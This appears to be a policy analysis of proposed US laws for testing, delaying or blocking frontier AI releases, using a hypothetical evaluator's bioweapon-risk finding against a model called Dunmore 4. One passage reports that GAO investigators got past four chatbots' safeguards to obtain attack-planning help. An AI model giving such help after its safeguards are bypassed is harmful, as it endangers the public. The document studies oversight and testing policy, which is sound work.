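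If Homeland Security issued an order, the developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

### Political misuse and delay

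Critics of a federal veto can point to the current administration. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that it treated Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and used opaque standards to judge national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An official with legal power to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor.

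Gottheimer's bill is particularly open to this objection. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a judge had recently found that officials illegally punished Anthropic for criticism when the department blacklisted the company. Much of the NSA's evidence would also be secret, so a developer that suspected retaliation would struggle to prove it.

Refusing to pass a law doesn't remove the danger, though, because the government found a way to stop Anthropic's models without one. Warner evidently thinks legislation can help. Two weeks before the letter, he proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). A statute could require officials to publish their reasons and treat equally capable models alike, as Anthropic's framework recommends. But it would constrain an administration only if it also barred officials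 from stopping models by other means, as the AEGIS draft tries to do.

Delay is a more ordinary problem. OpenAI released at least five models between early July and mid-November. With a review of up to 60 days for each, customers would have received every model later, including customers who use AI to find and repair security flaws. The reviews would not necessarily have reduced the number of releases, because each would have overlapped with the development of the next model.

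The requirement to review substantial modifications could delay a safety improvement. If a developer retrained a model to refuse dangerous requests, it might have to leave the old version on sale for a month while the NSA examined the new one. An exemption for urgent repairs would solve this, as long as developers couldn't use it to add new abilities.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". He wants the country to deploy AI safely and win the race. His stated aims leave open how much delay is worth accepting. Thirty days seems a modest delay for a model with a new and dangerous ability but a rather long one for a small upgrade, so the definition of a substantial modification may matter as much as the length of the review.

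### Dunmore 4 under the bills

Pell's finding comes fourteen days before Dunmore's launch. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would already have been testing Dunmore 4. If CAISI agreed with Pell, Dunmore would have to publish that conclusion and its own response about the filters, but could then launch on time.

Under the American AI Security Act, Dunmore would have submitted the model at least 30 days before launch, so Pell's report would arrive about halfway through the NSA's review. Pell could not demand anything, but the NSA could ask Dunmore for the report, extend the review and recommend a test of the complete system. The launch would probably slip by a few weeks. If the NSA did not finish its review, Dunmore could launch with the question unresolved.

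AEGIS would put more responsibility on Pell. If Pell were a registered evaluator and this were its official assessment, it would have to decide whether the risk was "imminent". Biological weapons are on the list, but Pell has shown only that a patient amateur could get detailed help, not that any particular attack is likely. If Pell reported the risk on the third day, Commerce would have eleven days to prepare a case. A judge might well order a short pause for a retest.

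Homeland Security could do nothing under the AI Kill Switch Act before launch. It might also lack the power to act after the later poisoning that kills several people, because the deaths could fall short of the Act's threshold of ten and Dunmore would argue that a model answering a user's question has not engaged in "unintended" conduct.

### What could pass in the next Congress

The bills have made little progress. The American AI Security Act is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act has been with the Homeland Security Committee since July. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants it passed before the session ends. OpenAI's blueprint was never a bill. AEGIS was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026),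 and no member of Congress is known to have introduced it since.

The most important negotiations were in the Senate. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a law that would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a company could challenge a block in federal court and that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests. They also considered a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). The senators had published no text when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall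 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

Attempts to move faster also failed. On 16 September the Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring a kill switch that the company, not the government, would operate. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that such a broad rule might reach search engines and medical software. Later that month a Republican objection also stopped Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that Warner would try again. One objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks for unanimous consent, so neither defeat shows how a majority would vote.

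Every unfinished bill expires on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress should be more receptive to these bills. Democrats will control both houses, Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, and Crowell & Moring think Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is joining the House with a plan for independently verified safety standards. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further. They have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new safety agency exists, which would block a whole category of models regardless of their test results.

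Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. In September President Trump said existing law was adequate and suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI companies. Supporters will therefore need many Republican votes. Thune has said Congress can put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race, so some agreement is possible.

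Compulsory testing seems more likely to pass than a power to block releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Klobuchar, Gottheimer and Warner all support some version of compulsory testing, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a model and on what evidence. It may be even harder to agree on whether federal rules should replace state rules. Developers want them to, and the Senate negotiators considered including this in the same bill as the blocking power. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than the federal standard.

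## From an evaluator's referral to a shutdown order: the FRONTIER Act day by day

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator's adverse finding would not block a release by itself, but an urgent warning could lead the commerce secretary to suspend the model. The Act is still a bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote possible in December. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, but the only full text is still the July version, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

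### Who would need a licensed evaluator

The bill requires a "very large frontier developer" to hire an IVO. To count as very large, a company and its affiliates must have had revenue above $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A start-up with few customers would not need an IVO, even if it had raised billions and trained a powerful model. The secretary could still issue it an emergency order, because those orders apply to any developer of a frontier model.

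A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, which seems fair. The bill creates the position in a single definition and provides no money except a registration fee meant to cover only the cost of registration.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence before hiring one. The first assessment might therefore come well over a year after the bill became law, but the emergency powers would be available immediately.

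### A standard that weighs benefits against risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means the safeguards are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do.

This standard is awkward for a safety evaluator. Pell knows how to attack safeguards, but not how to put a value on faster drug research. A very useful model could also pass with a serious flaw. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion, its expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion, and a filter costing $1 million would halve that harm. The model meets the standard without the filter. Under a better rule, passing would also depend on whether the developer had left out a safeguard clearly worth its cost.

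The bill excludes risks from information that is available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Dunmore's argument that its model's answers were available in a library would therefore become a legal defence. Pell's best reply would be its notes on the mistakes the model corrected. Dunmore would find it harder to argue, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models give the same help. It could still try, because another part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available".

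The developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The risk of losing its whole business would give an IVO a useful reason not to be lenient with the developer paying it. It might also encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of.

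### The ordinary track

Suppose the bill is in force, Dunmore is large enough, and Pell is its licensed IVO. Pell would now have a right to the complete system. Dunmore could owe up to $1 million a day for withholding it, and the attorney general could ask a court to order access.

Pell would have to report at least every six months, but not before each launch. If it delivered its regular report fourteen days before the launch of Dunmore 4, the deadlines would fall like this:

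- **Day 0.** Pell sends its report to Dunmore and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The report identifies the weak safeguards and recommends corrections.
- **Day 14, launch day.** Dunmore must tell Pell in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- **Day 21.** Pell must give Dunmore a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **Day 30.** Dunmore must send the Under Secretary a report that includes Pell's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of Pell's original report.

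A new model might instead put Dunmore on a faster track, which applies when new information overturns an earlier favourable assessment. Pell would have seven days to report after concluding that this had happened. Dunmore would then have seven days to answer and Pell seven more to give its opinion, so the file would reach the Under Secretary by day 21. Even if Pell reported at once, its opinion might not arrive until launch day.

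Dunmore could still release the model after a negative opinion, because the provisions on IVOs don't forbid release or require a developer to carry out the recommendations. Dunmore would break the law by misrepresenting its plans in its report to the Under Secretary, but it could honestly say that it planned to do nothing. The public might not learn of the negative opinion, because Dunmore would have to publish only the report that preceded the opinion.

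The bill's rules on safety frameworks could give the opinion more force. A large developer would have to comply with its own framework. If it didn't, the attorney general could seek an injunction, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developer's reports. If Dunmore's framework forbade the release, a judge could block it without first deciding whether the statute allows injunctions, a question California's SB 53 leaves open.

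The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and might try to use them to make every developer promise not to release a model without a favourable opinion. Developers would object that Congress had asked them to explain how they decide on a release, not to give an IVO a veto. Another clause calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears in a list about licensing IVOs, so it may not cover developers. A court would probably want clearer wording before letting an official create a release ban this way.

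Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but asked Congress for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What counts as imminent

Pell would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of determining that Dunmore 4 fell short of the standard in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act without a referral. The bill sets no deadline for responding to one, so the secretary could also ignore it.

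The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a catastrophe will happen. Read literally, this is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because it covers a present or impending risk of a catastrophe that is still far off. For example, a model that goes on sale in two weeks and could help someone make a weapon next year would qualify.

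Dunmore would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. It could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition.

### Counting from the day of service

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. The developer would normally first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing and soon afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

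| Day after service | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the secretary to send the order and its basis to Congress |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if it has not ended already |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

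The secretary would have 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse seven days after that decision or on day 45, whichever came first. A developer would therefore have good reason to request the hearing immediately. A request on day 1 would lead to a decision by day 31 and end the provisional order by day 38, but a request on day 10 could leave the order in force until day 45.

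The secretary could replace the provisional order with a final one only while the provisional order was in effect. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and could come only after the hearing decision. If the developer never asked for a hearing, the secretary could issue the final order once the ten days had passed. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

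Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. A developer could apply to have an order lifted and get an answer within 14 days.

An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, or be limited to certain customers or uses. It would still apply if the developer renamed the model and, unless it provided otherwise, would also cover modified versions and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's answers.

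In the Dunmore case, suppose Pell makes its referral eleven days before launch and the secretary gives Dunmore four days' notice. Dunmore's sensible move is to hand over the complete system and postpone the launch for a retest. If it refuses, then seven days before launch the secretary serves a provisional order forbidding the release until the filters pass. Dunmore requests a hearing the next day. Without a final order, it would be free to launch 31 days late at worst.

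### The evidence and the courts

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show Dunmore all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in the federal rules on suspending government contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

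No court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except to hear claims that the emergency powers, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violate the Constitution. The exception doesn't clearly cover other complaints, such as a developer's claim that officials issued a particular order to punish it for criticising them. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear if it meant to keep constitutional claims out of court.

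Congress has some reason to delay review, since a judge could otherwise put a dangerous model back on sale before anyone had examined it properly. Courts have accepted similar limits in other fields. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a bar on early challenges to pollution clean-up orders. But a company could refuse to obey those orders and get a full court hearing before paying any penalty. The FRONTIER Act offers no clear equivalent, so its delay in review is more open to challenge.

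Once there was a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule. The judge could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that this standard requires an official to consider the important evidence and explain the decision rationally. The judge doesn't decide whether the official was right, and courts are especially reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions, so a developer that merely disagreed with Pell's test would probably lose. Dunmore would have a better case if the secretary had ignored its filters altogether.

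Suing would not suspend the order. Courts normally grant temporary relief to a party that will probably win and meets certain other conditions, but under this bill the judge could suspend a final order only after determining that it was unlawful. The developer would in effect have to win the case first, so the model could easily stay off the market for most of the 90 days.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A fine of that size might not deter a company with annual sales of $20 billion, which takes in about $55 million a day. The other sanctions probably would. The attorney general could get an injunction without showing irreparable harm, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

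### When a provisional order simply lapses

If the secretary issued no final order by day 45, the developer could release the model. The secretary could no longer issue a final order, because a final order has to replace a provisional one that is still in effect. Nor could the secretary issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts were materially different. A new test showing that Dunmore's filters also failed would probably meet that condition.

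A judge may review a provisional order only after a final order has been issued. If the provisional order lapsed without one, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified the suspension, and the developer could bring only a constitutional claim. The public might not know about the provisional order, because the secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed.

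The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have seen the government's evidence and demanded a hearing, which would have been a big improvement. But the secretary could still have kept the models off the market for 18 days, then ended the order without a judge ever ruling on whether it was justified. Congress could fix this by letting a developer challenge an order after it lapses, even if a court could only declare that the order had been unlawful.

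### Immunity that covers only one kind of mistake

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed. People injured by the model, or their families, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the Act and the regulations would be protected even from those suits.

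Some protection of this kind is probably necessary, because few evaluators could afford insurance against a catastrophe. But it protects an IVO that wrongly passes a dangerous model, not one that wrongly fails a safe model. If Pell's warning was mistaken, the immunity would not stop Dunmore from suing over lost sales, because those would not be losses from a catastrophe. Pell could answer that the Act required the referral, which would be a good defence but not immunity.

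The threat of losing its licence would push an IVO towards caution, which partly offsets the imbalance. Congress could still improve the bill by extending the immunity to honest, documented warnings.

### The only federal route, for some reasons

The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. Because this rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, it might help a company facing an informal request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

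But an official could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. In June, Commerce cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence services. It could cite that risk again and argue that the export rules still applied. Anthropic would reply that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is enough under the bill. It could point to David Sacks's comment about a "cyber weapon". Judges sometimes examine whether an official explanation is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, finding it contrived.

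The clause could also have a perverse effect, because an official who called a danger catastrophic would have to follow the new procedure, while one who called it a more ordinary security problem could still use older laws that protect the developer less. The AEGIS draft, which would require Commerce to go to a judge first, bars other federal action more broadly.

### Trahan's November revisions

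The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of the laws targeted. The text would also displace a state law that required an outside evaluator's approval before release. A simple ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one New York repealed, might survive because it concerns none of those three subjects.

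Under a new summary that Trahan released on 19 November, the federal Act would be a floor instead of a ceiling, overriding only state laws less protective than itself. A state could then perhaps require a passing assessment before release, even though the federal Act would not. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text.

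Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these accounts mentions a ban on release after a negative opinion, or earlier court review of provisional orders.

Rep. Jay Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In July his office promoted the bill as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and a federal floor would give up that uniformity.

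## Resolving a dispute over a failed assessment

Disputes over failed assessments can drag on if the parties ask lawyers to settle technical questions or engineers to settle legal ones. Dunmore and Pell have argued about Dunmore 4's filters ever since Pell reported its finding, but nobody has tested them yet. A competent tester with the complete system could probably find out within a week whether the filters stop Pell's method, while a hearing under the FRONTIER Act could take a month.

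### What are the two sides arguing about?

Each side should start by writing down exactly what it disputes. The answer usually points to a suitable forum.

| Question in dispute | Suitable forum | In the Dunmore case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test measure the danger? | A technical panel | Does correcting a beginner's mistakes make a real weapon more likely? |
| Did the model cross the threshold? | A retest with more attempts | How often did Pell's testers succeed, and how often is too often? |
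| Do the safeguards suffice? | A second evaluator with the complete system | Do the filters stop Pell's method? |
| Did the evaluator have adequate access? | An agency hearing, or a neutral expert if there is no agency | Did Dunmore ignore Pell's requests? |
| Does anyone have authority to act? | A court | Can an official lawfully forbid the launch? |

A developer can raise several of these questions at once. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past each platform's safeguards and obtained usable information in under 12 hours of testing. Anthropic objected that the investigators had run too few trials for the results to be statistically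 significant, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience.

More trials would answer Anthropic's objection but not OpenAI's. Answering OpenAI's would require a comparison with people who plan the same attack without a chatbot. Anthropic's objection matters for conclusions about how often an attacker would succeed or which company's safeguards are worst, because those require many attempts. It doesn't affect the conclusion that a bypass exists, which one success is enough to prove.

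### A drug company's seven years of appeals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long-established procedure for contested refusals. If it won't approve a medicine, it sends the company a letter that describes every deficiency it has identified and, when possible, recommends how to fix it. Under *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), the company can correct the problems and resubmit, which usually starts a new review of two or six months. It can also withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

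A company that disputes the science can appeal to the next level of FDA management, which has 30 days to respond to most such appeals, according to the agency's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*. The company may suggest that the agency consult outside experts, but the agency decides whether to do so.

This works well when a company has left something out, but it worked badly for Vanda Pharmaceuticals, which applied in 2018 to sell an existing sleep drug as a treatment for jet lag. In two of its three main trials, researchers simulated jet lag in a laboratory by shifting volunteers' bedtimes by several hours. BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag* reports that the FDA considered this too unlike real travel, which involves noise, confinement and reduced oxygen. The agency also said that the trials had measured how sleepy people felt but not how well they functioned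 the next day. AI developers similarly complain that invented test scenarios are unrealistic, as Anthropic did about Apollo's.

The FDA refused to give Vanda a hearing because it saw no real factual dispute, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in August 2025. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Garcia (2025) called the disagreement a "battle of experts", which an agency can't settle without a hearing. The FDA could have skipped the hearing if Vanda's evidence had a conclusive flaw, but Vanda's experts had given detailed reasons and cited studies. The court did not decide which experts were right.

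Vanda lost on two other points. The court let the FDA require a jet lag drug to improve next-day functioning as well as sleep, because the agency had taken that definition from the standard diagnostic manual. It also let the FDA ignore Vanda's late request for a narrower approval, for insomnia alone. An AI developer would probably do better to challenge the measurement than the standard. It should also propose any compromise, such as a release to approved customers only, at the beginning.

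The delay is the most worrying part of the story, because few frontier models would still be worth selling after such a long wait. According to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*, the application had been pending for almost 2,000 days when another court ordered the FDA in 2024 to decide or hold a hearing. The agency rejected the drug again in January 2026, then granted a hearing in March, which Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Vanda Announces FDA Grants Landmark Hearing for HETLIOZ® in Jet Lag Disorder* (2026) says may be the first of its kind in over 40 years. Throughout the dispute, Vanda could not market the drug for jet lag.

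### A fourteen-day procedure

Pell reported fourteen days before the launch. Suppose a law or contract lets a neutral official hold back Dunmore 4 while the parties resolve their dispute. If both cooperate, they could finish before launch day.

| Day after Pell's report | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pell gives its reasons in writing |
| 2 | Pell hands over its evidence, and Dunmore hands over the complete system |
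| 4 | Dunmore replies |
| 5–11 | A second evaluator runs a retest |
| 13 | The official decides |
| 15 | Deadline for either side to appeal |

Pell should give written reasons that name the version it tested, the safeguards that were on, the number of attempts and the standard the model failed. It should also say what result would change its conclusion, which is harder than listing the test details but more useful.

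Nobody can properly contest a secret standard, such as the one in the US government's unpublished testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents about the framework even after a nonprofit sued for them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither officials nor the companies have to release the results of a review. Participating companies may know more than the public does, but an outside expert can't check whether officials applied the standard correctly without seeing it.

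**Access to the evidence.** Dunmore needs to see what Pell's testers typed and what the model answered. But if it gets all of Pell's questions, it can train the model to refuse those and little else. For this reason, Scale AI kept back the data from a 600-question chemistry test it built with the government's testing centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains. Pell could give Dunmore the full record of every successful attempt and keep similar, unused questions for the retest.

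In its reply, Dunmore should accept or dispute each point, with evidence. In the Vanda case, the court contrasted the company's detailed expert statements with "general and unsupported" ones, which would not have earned a hearing. Dunmore's claim that its filters work is unsupported until it produces test results. It could also offer a fix, perhaps by blocking the relevant biology questions for unverified users.

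Neither side should choose the second evaluator, who will run the retest. The official could draw a name from a list that both sides had accepted in advance. The new evaluator should repeat Pell's method on the complete system and then try its own methods.

All parties should agree on the pass mark before the retest begins. The FDA objected to Vanda's trials partly because the company had not chosen some of its statistical analysis in advance, which makes a chance success more likely. An evaluator could make the same mistake by trying many definitions of failure until the model met one.

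The pass mark also has to reflect how persistent an attacker might be. If testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone willing to try several hundred times would probably get through. A pass should therefore mean that the safeguards hold against a stated amount of effort, not just that most attempts fail.

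If Dunmore repairs the filters before the retest, a pass won't show whether Pell was right about the original version, but it may still be all anyone needs to know before the launch.

The two evaluators might agree about what the model said but disagree about whether it would help an amateur build a weapon. More testing would not settle that, but a small panel of biologists and weapons specialists could read the answers and vote within several days, with any dissent in writing. The panel might also be wrong, but the question would at least be within its members' expertise.

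The official should either release the model, with or without conditions, or extend the hold until a stated date. Sexton recommends that any decision to block a model have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

### How much does a failed test prove?

Suppose that 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also fails 5% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

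When dangerous models are rare, most of the models that fail even a fairly accurate test are safe. For example, if 200 out of 10,000 models are dangerous, and the test fails 180 of those and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones, only 180 of the 670 failed models (about 27%) are dangerous.

If the 670 models take a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 162 of the 180 dangerous models and about 25 of the 490 safe ones fail it. A model that fails both tests has about an 87% chance of being dangerous. If a model fails the first test but passes the second, the chance is about 4%, still about twice the 2% it started with.

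The calculation depends heavily on the second test being independent of the first. Two evaluators may use the same automated grader, share a mistaken belief about what helps an amateur, or both test the model without its filters. A safe model that failed the first test for one of these reasons will probably fail the second too. The table assumes that the second test still catches 90% of the dangerous models.

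| Chance that a safe model fails again after failing once | Chance of danger after two failures |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent tests) | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% |

If the second test gets the same things right and wrong as the first, the chance stays at 27%. A second evaluator that also lacked Dunmore's filters would therefore add very little, however good its staff were. A retest should change whatever the developer says was wrong with the first test.

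The chance of danger after a failure also depends on the share of models assumed to be dangerous before the test. If that share were 20% instead of 2%, a single failure would mean an 82% chance of danger. A developer that has already found dangerous biological capability in its model can't fairly assume 2%. The two sides might agree about everything that happened in the test but disagree about the danger because they started from different estimates.

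### When a hold is worth its cost

A 27% chance of danger may or may not justify a delay. As a rough rule, a delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger multiplied by the harm the delay would prevent is greater than the losses from waiting.

Suppose that a two-week hold costs Dunmore and its customers $100 million, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that a dangerous model would have a 0.5% chance of causing one during those two weeks. If the model is dangerous, the hold would prevent an expected $500 million of harm. The hold is therefore justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 20% ($100 million divided by $500 million). One failed test would put that probability at 27%, enough to justify the hold, and an independent pass would lower it to 4%, enough to end it. If a dangerous model had only a 0.25% chance of causing a catastrophe in those weeks, the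 threshold would be 40%, and one failure would not justify the hold.

Publishing a model's weights changes the result, because an official can't withdraw them later. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe at any time after publication, the bar would fall to 1%. That is below the 2% starting chance, so it would make sense to test the model before publishing its weights even if nobody had reported a problem. One pass after a failure would not be enough to justify publication either.

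Nobody can precisely estimate the harm from a delay or a catastrophe, and each side will argue for figures that suit it. Doing the calculation still requires them to identify which figure they dispute. It also shows why a developer should not have the final word on a hold: the developer bears much of the losses from delay, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Delay can also do harm beyond lost profit, since some customers use these models to find software flaws before criminals do.

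### Who has to prove what in the meantime

A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the FDA can refuse a new drug application (NDA) if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if the company has supplied too little information to tell, or if the company won't let inspectors see its facilities and records.

Once a drug is approved, doubts about it tend to favour the company. A trial published in 2019 found no benefit from Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the maker contested the proposal and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

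For a hosted AI model, it seems sensible to split the burden of proof between the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator should first have to show a failure that others can reproduce and that breaches a stated standard, which should be enough for a hold of about two weeks. The developer should then have to show that the complete system passes, because it controls the model, the filters and the logs. If it withholds them, the official should assume that they would not have helped its case. A developer that wants to publish weights should carry the whole burden from the start.

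Developers will object, reasonably, that this makes it too easy to stop a launch. But if the industry released 30 frontier models a year, the test in the example would wrongly fail only one or two of them. A two-week delay for each seems tolerable if a fair retest follows, but three months would be too long. To extend the hold, the official should therefore need a second failure or proof that the developer obstructed the retest.

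### Before and after an urgent order

In the United States, an official who stops a release must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Mark and Scher explain that the government can do this by providing notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is necessary using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

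The government normally has to hold some kind of hearing before revoking a licence. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who was involved in an accident and didn't post security for the damage. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state first had to consider whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher think a court might similarly require a hearing before the government revoked a developer's licence.

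Officials can act before holding a hearing in an emergency, for example to seize diseased food, but they must then offer one quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, partly because an expert had vouched for the test. But the trainer won because the law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

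How quickly the government must resolve a dispute depends on the case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension. An AI developer could argue that 90 days is most of a model's useful life. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, the government may have to decide even faster.

An official who has thirteen days before the launch of Dunmore 4 has no excuse for failing to give the developer notice and a chance to reply. The official could justify acting at once if they learned of the danger only an hour before someone published the weights, but the order should still describe the finding in enough detail for the developer to start testing a fix right away. Anthropic said that the June export order did not include such details.

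Whoever decides the dispute should not be the person who made the finding, or answer to someone with an interest in the outcome. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the government's testing centre to report to it informally. That alone probably wouldn't make a decision unlawful, because courts presume that officials are impartial. But a developer that had quarrelled with the White House would find it hard to trust the centre's findings and would want someone else to run the retest.

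Developers may have less protection under a licensing law, because due process protects an interest that someone already has. Mark and Scher point out that an applicant's hope of getting a licence may not count as one. They advise legislators to state when the entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless the developer renews them.

### Secret evidence

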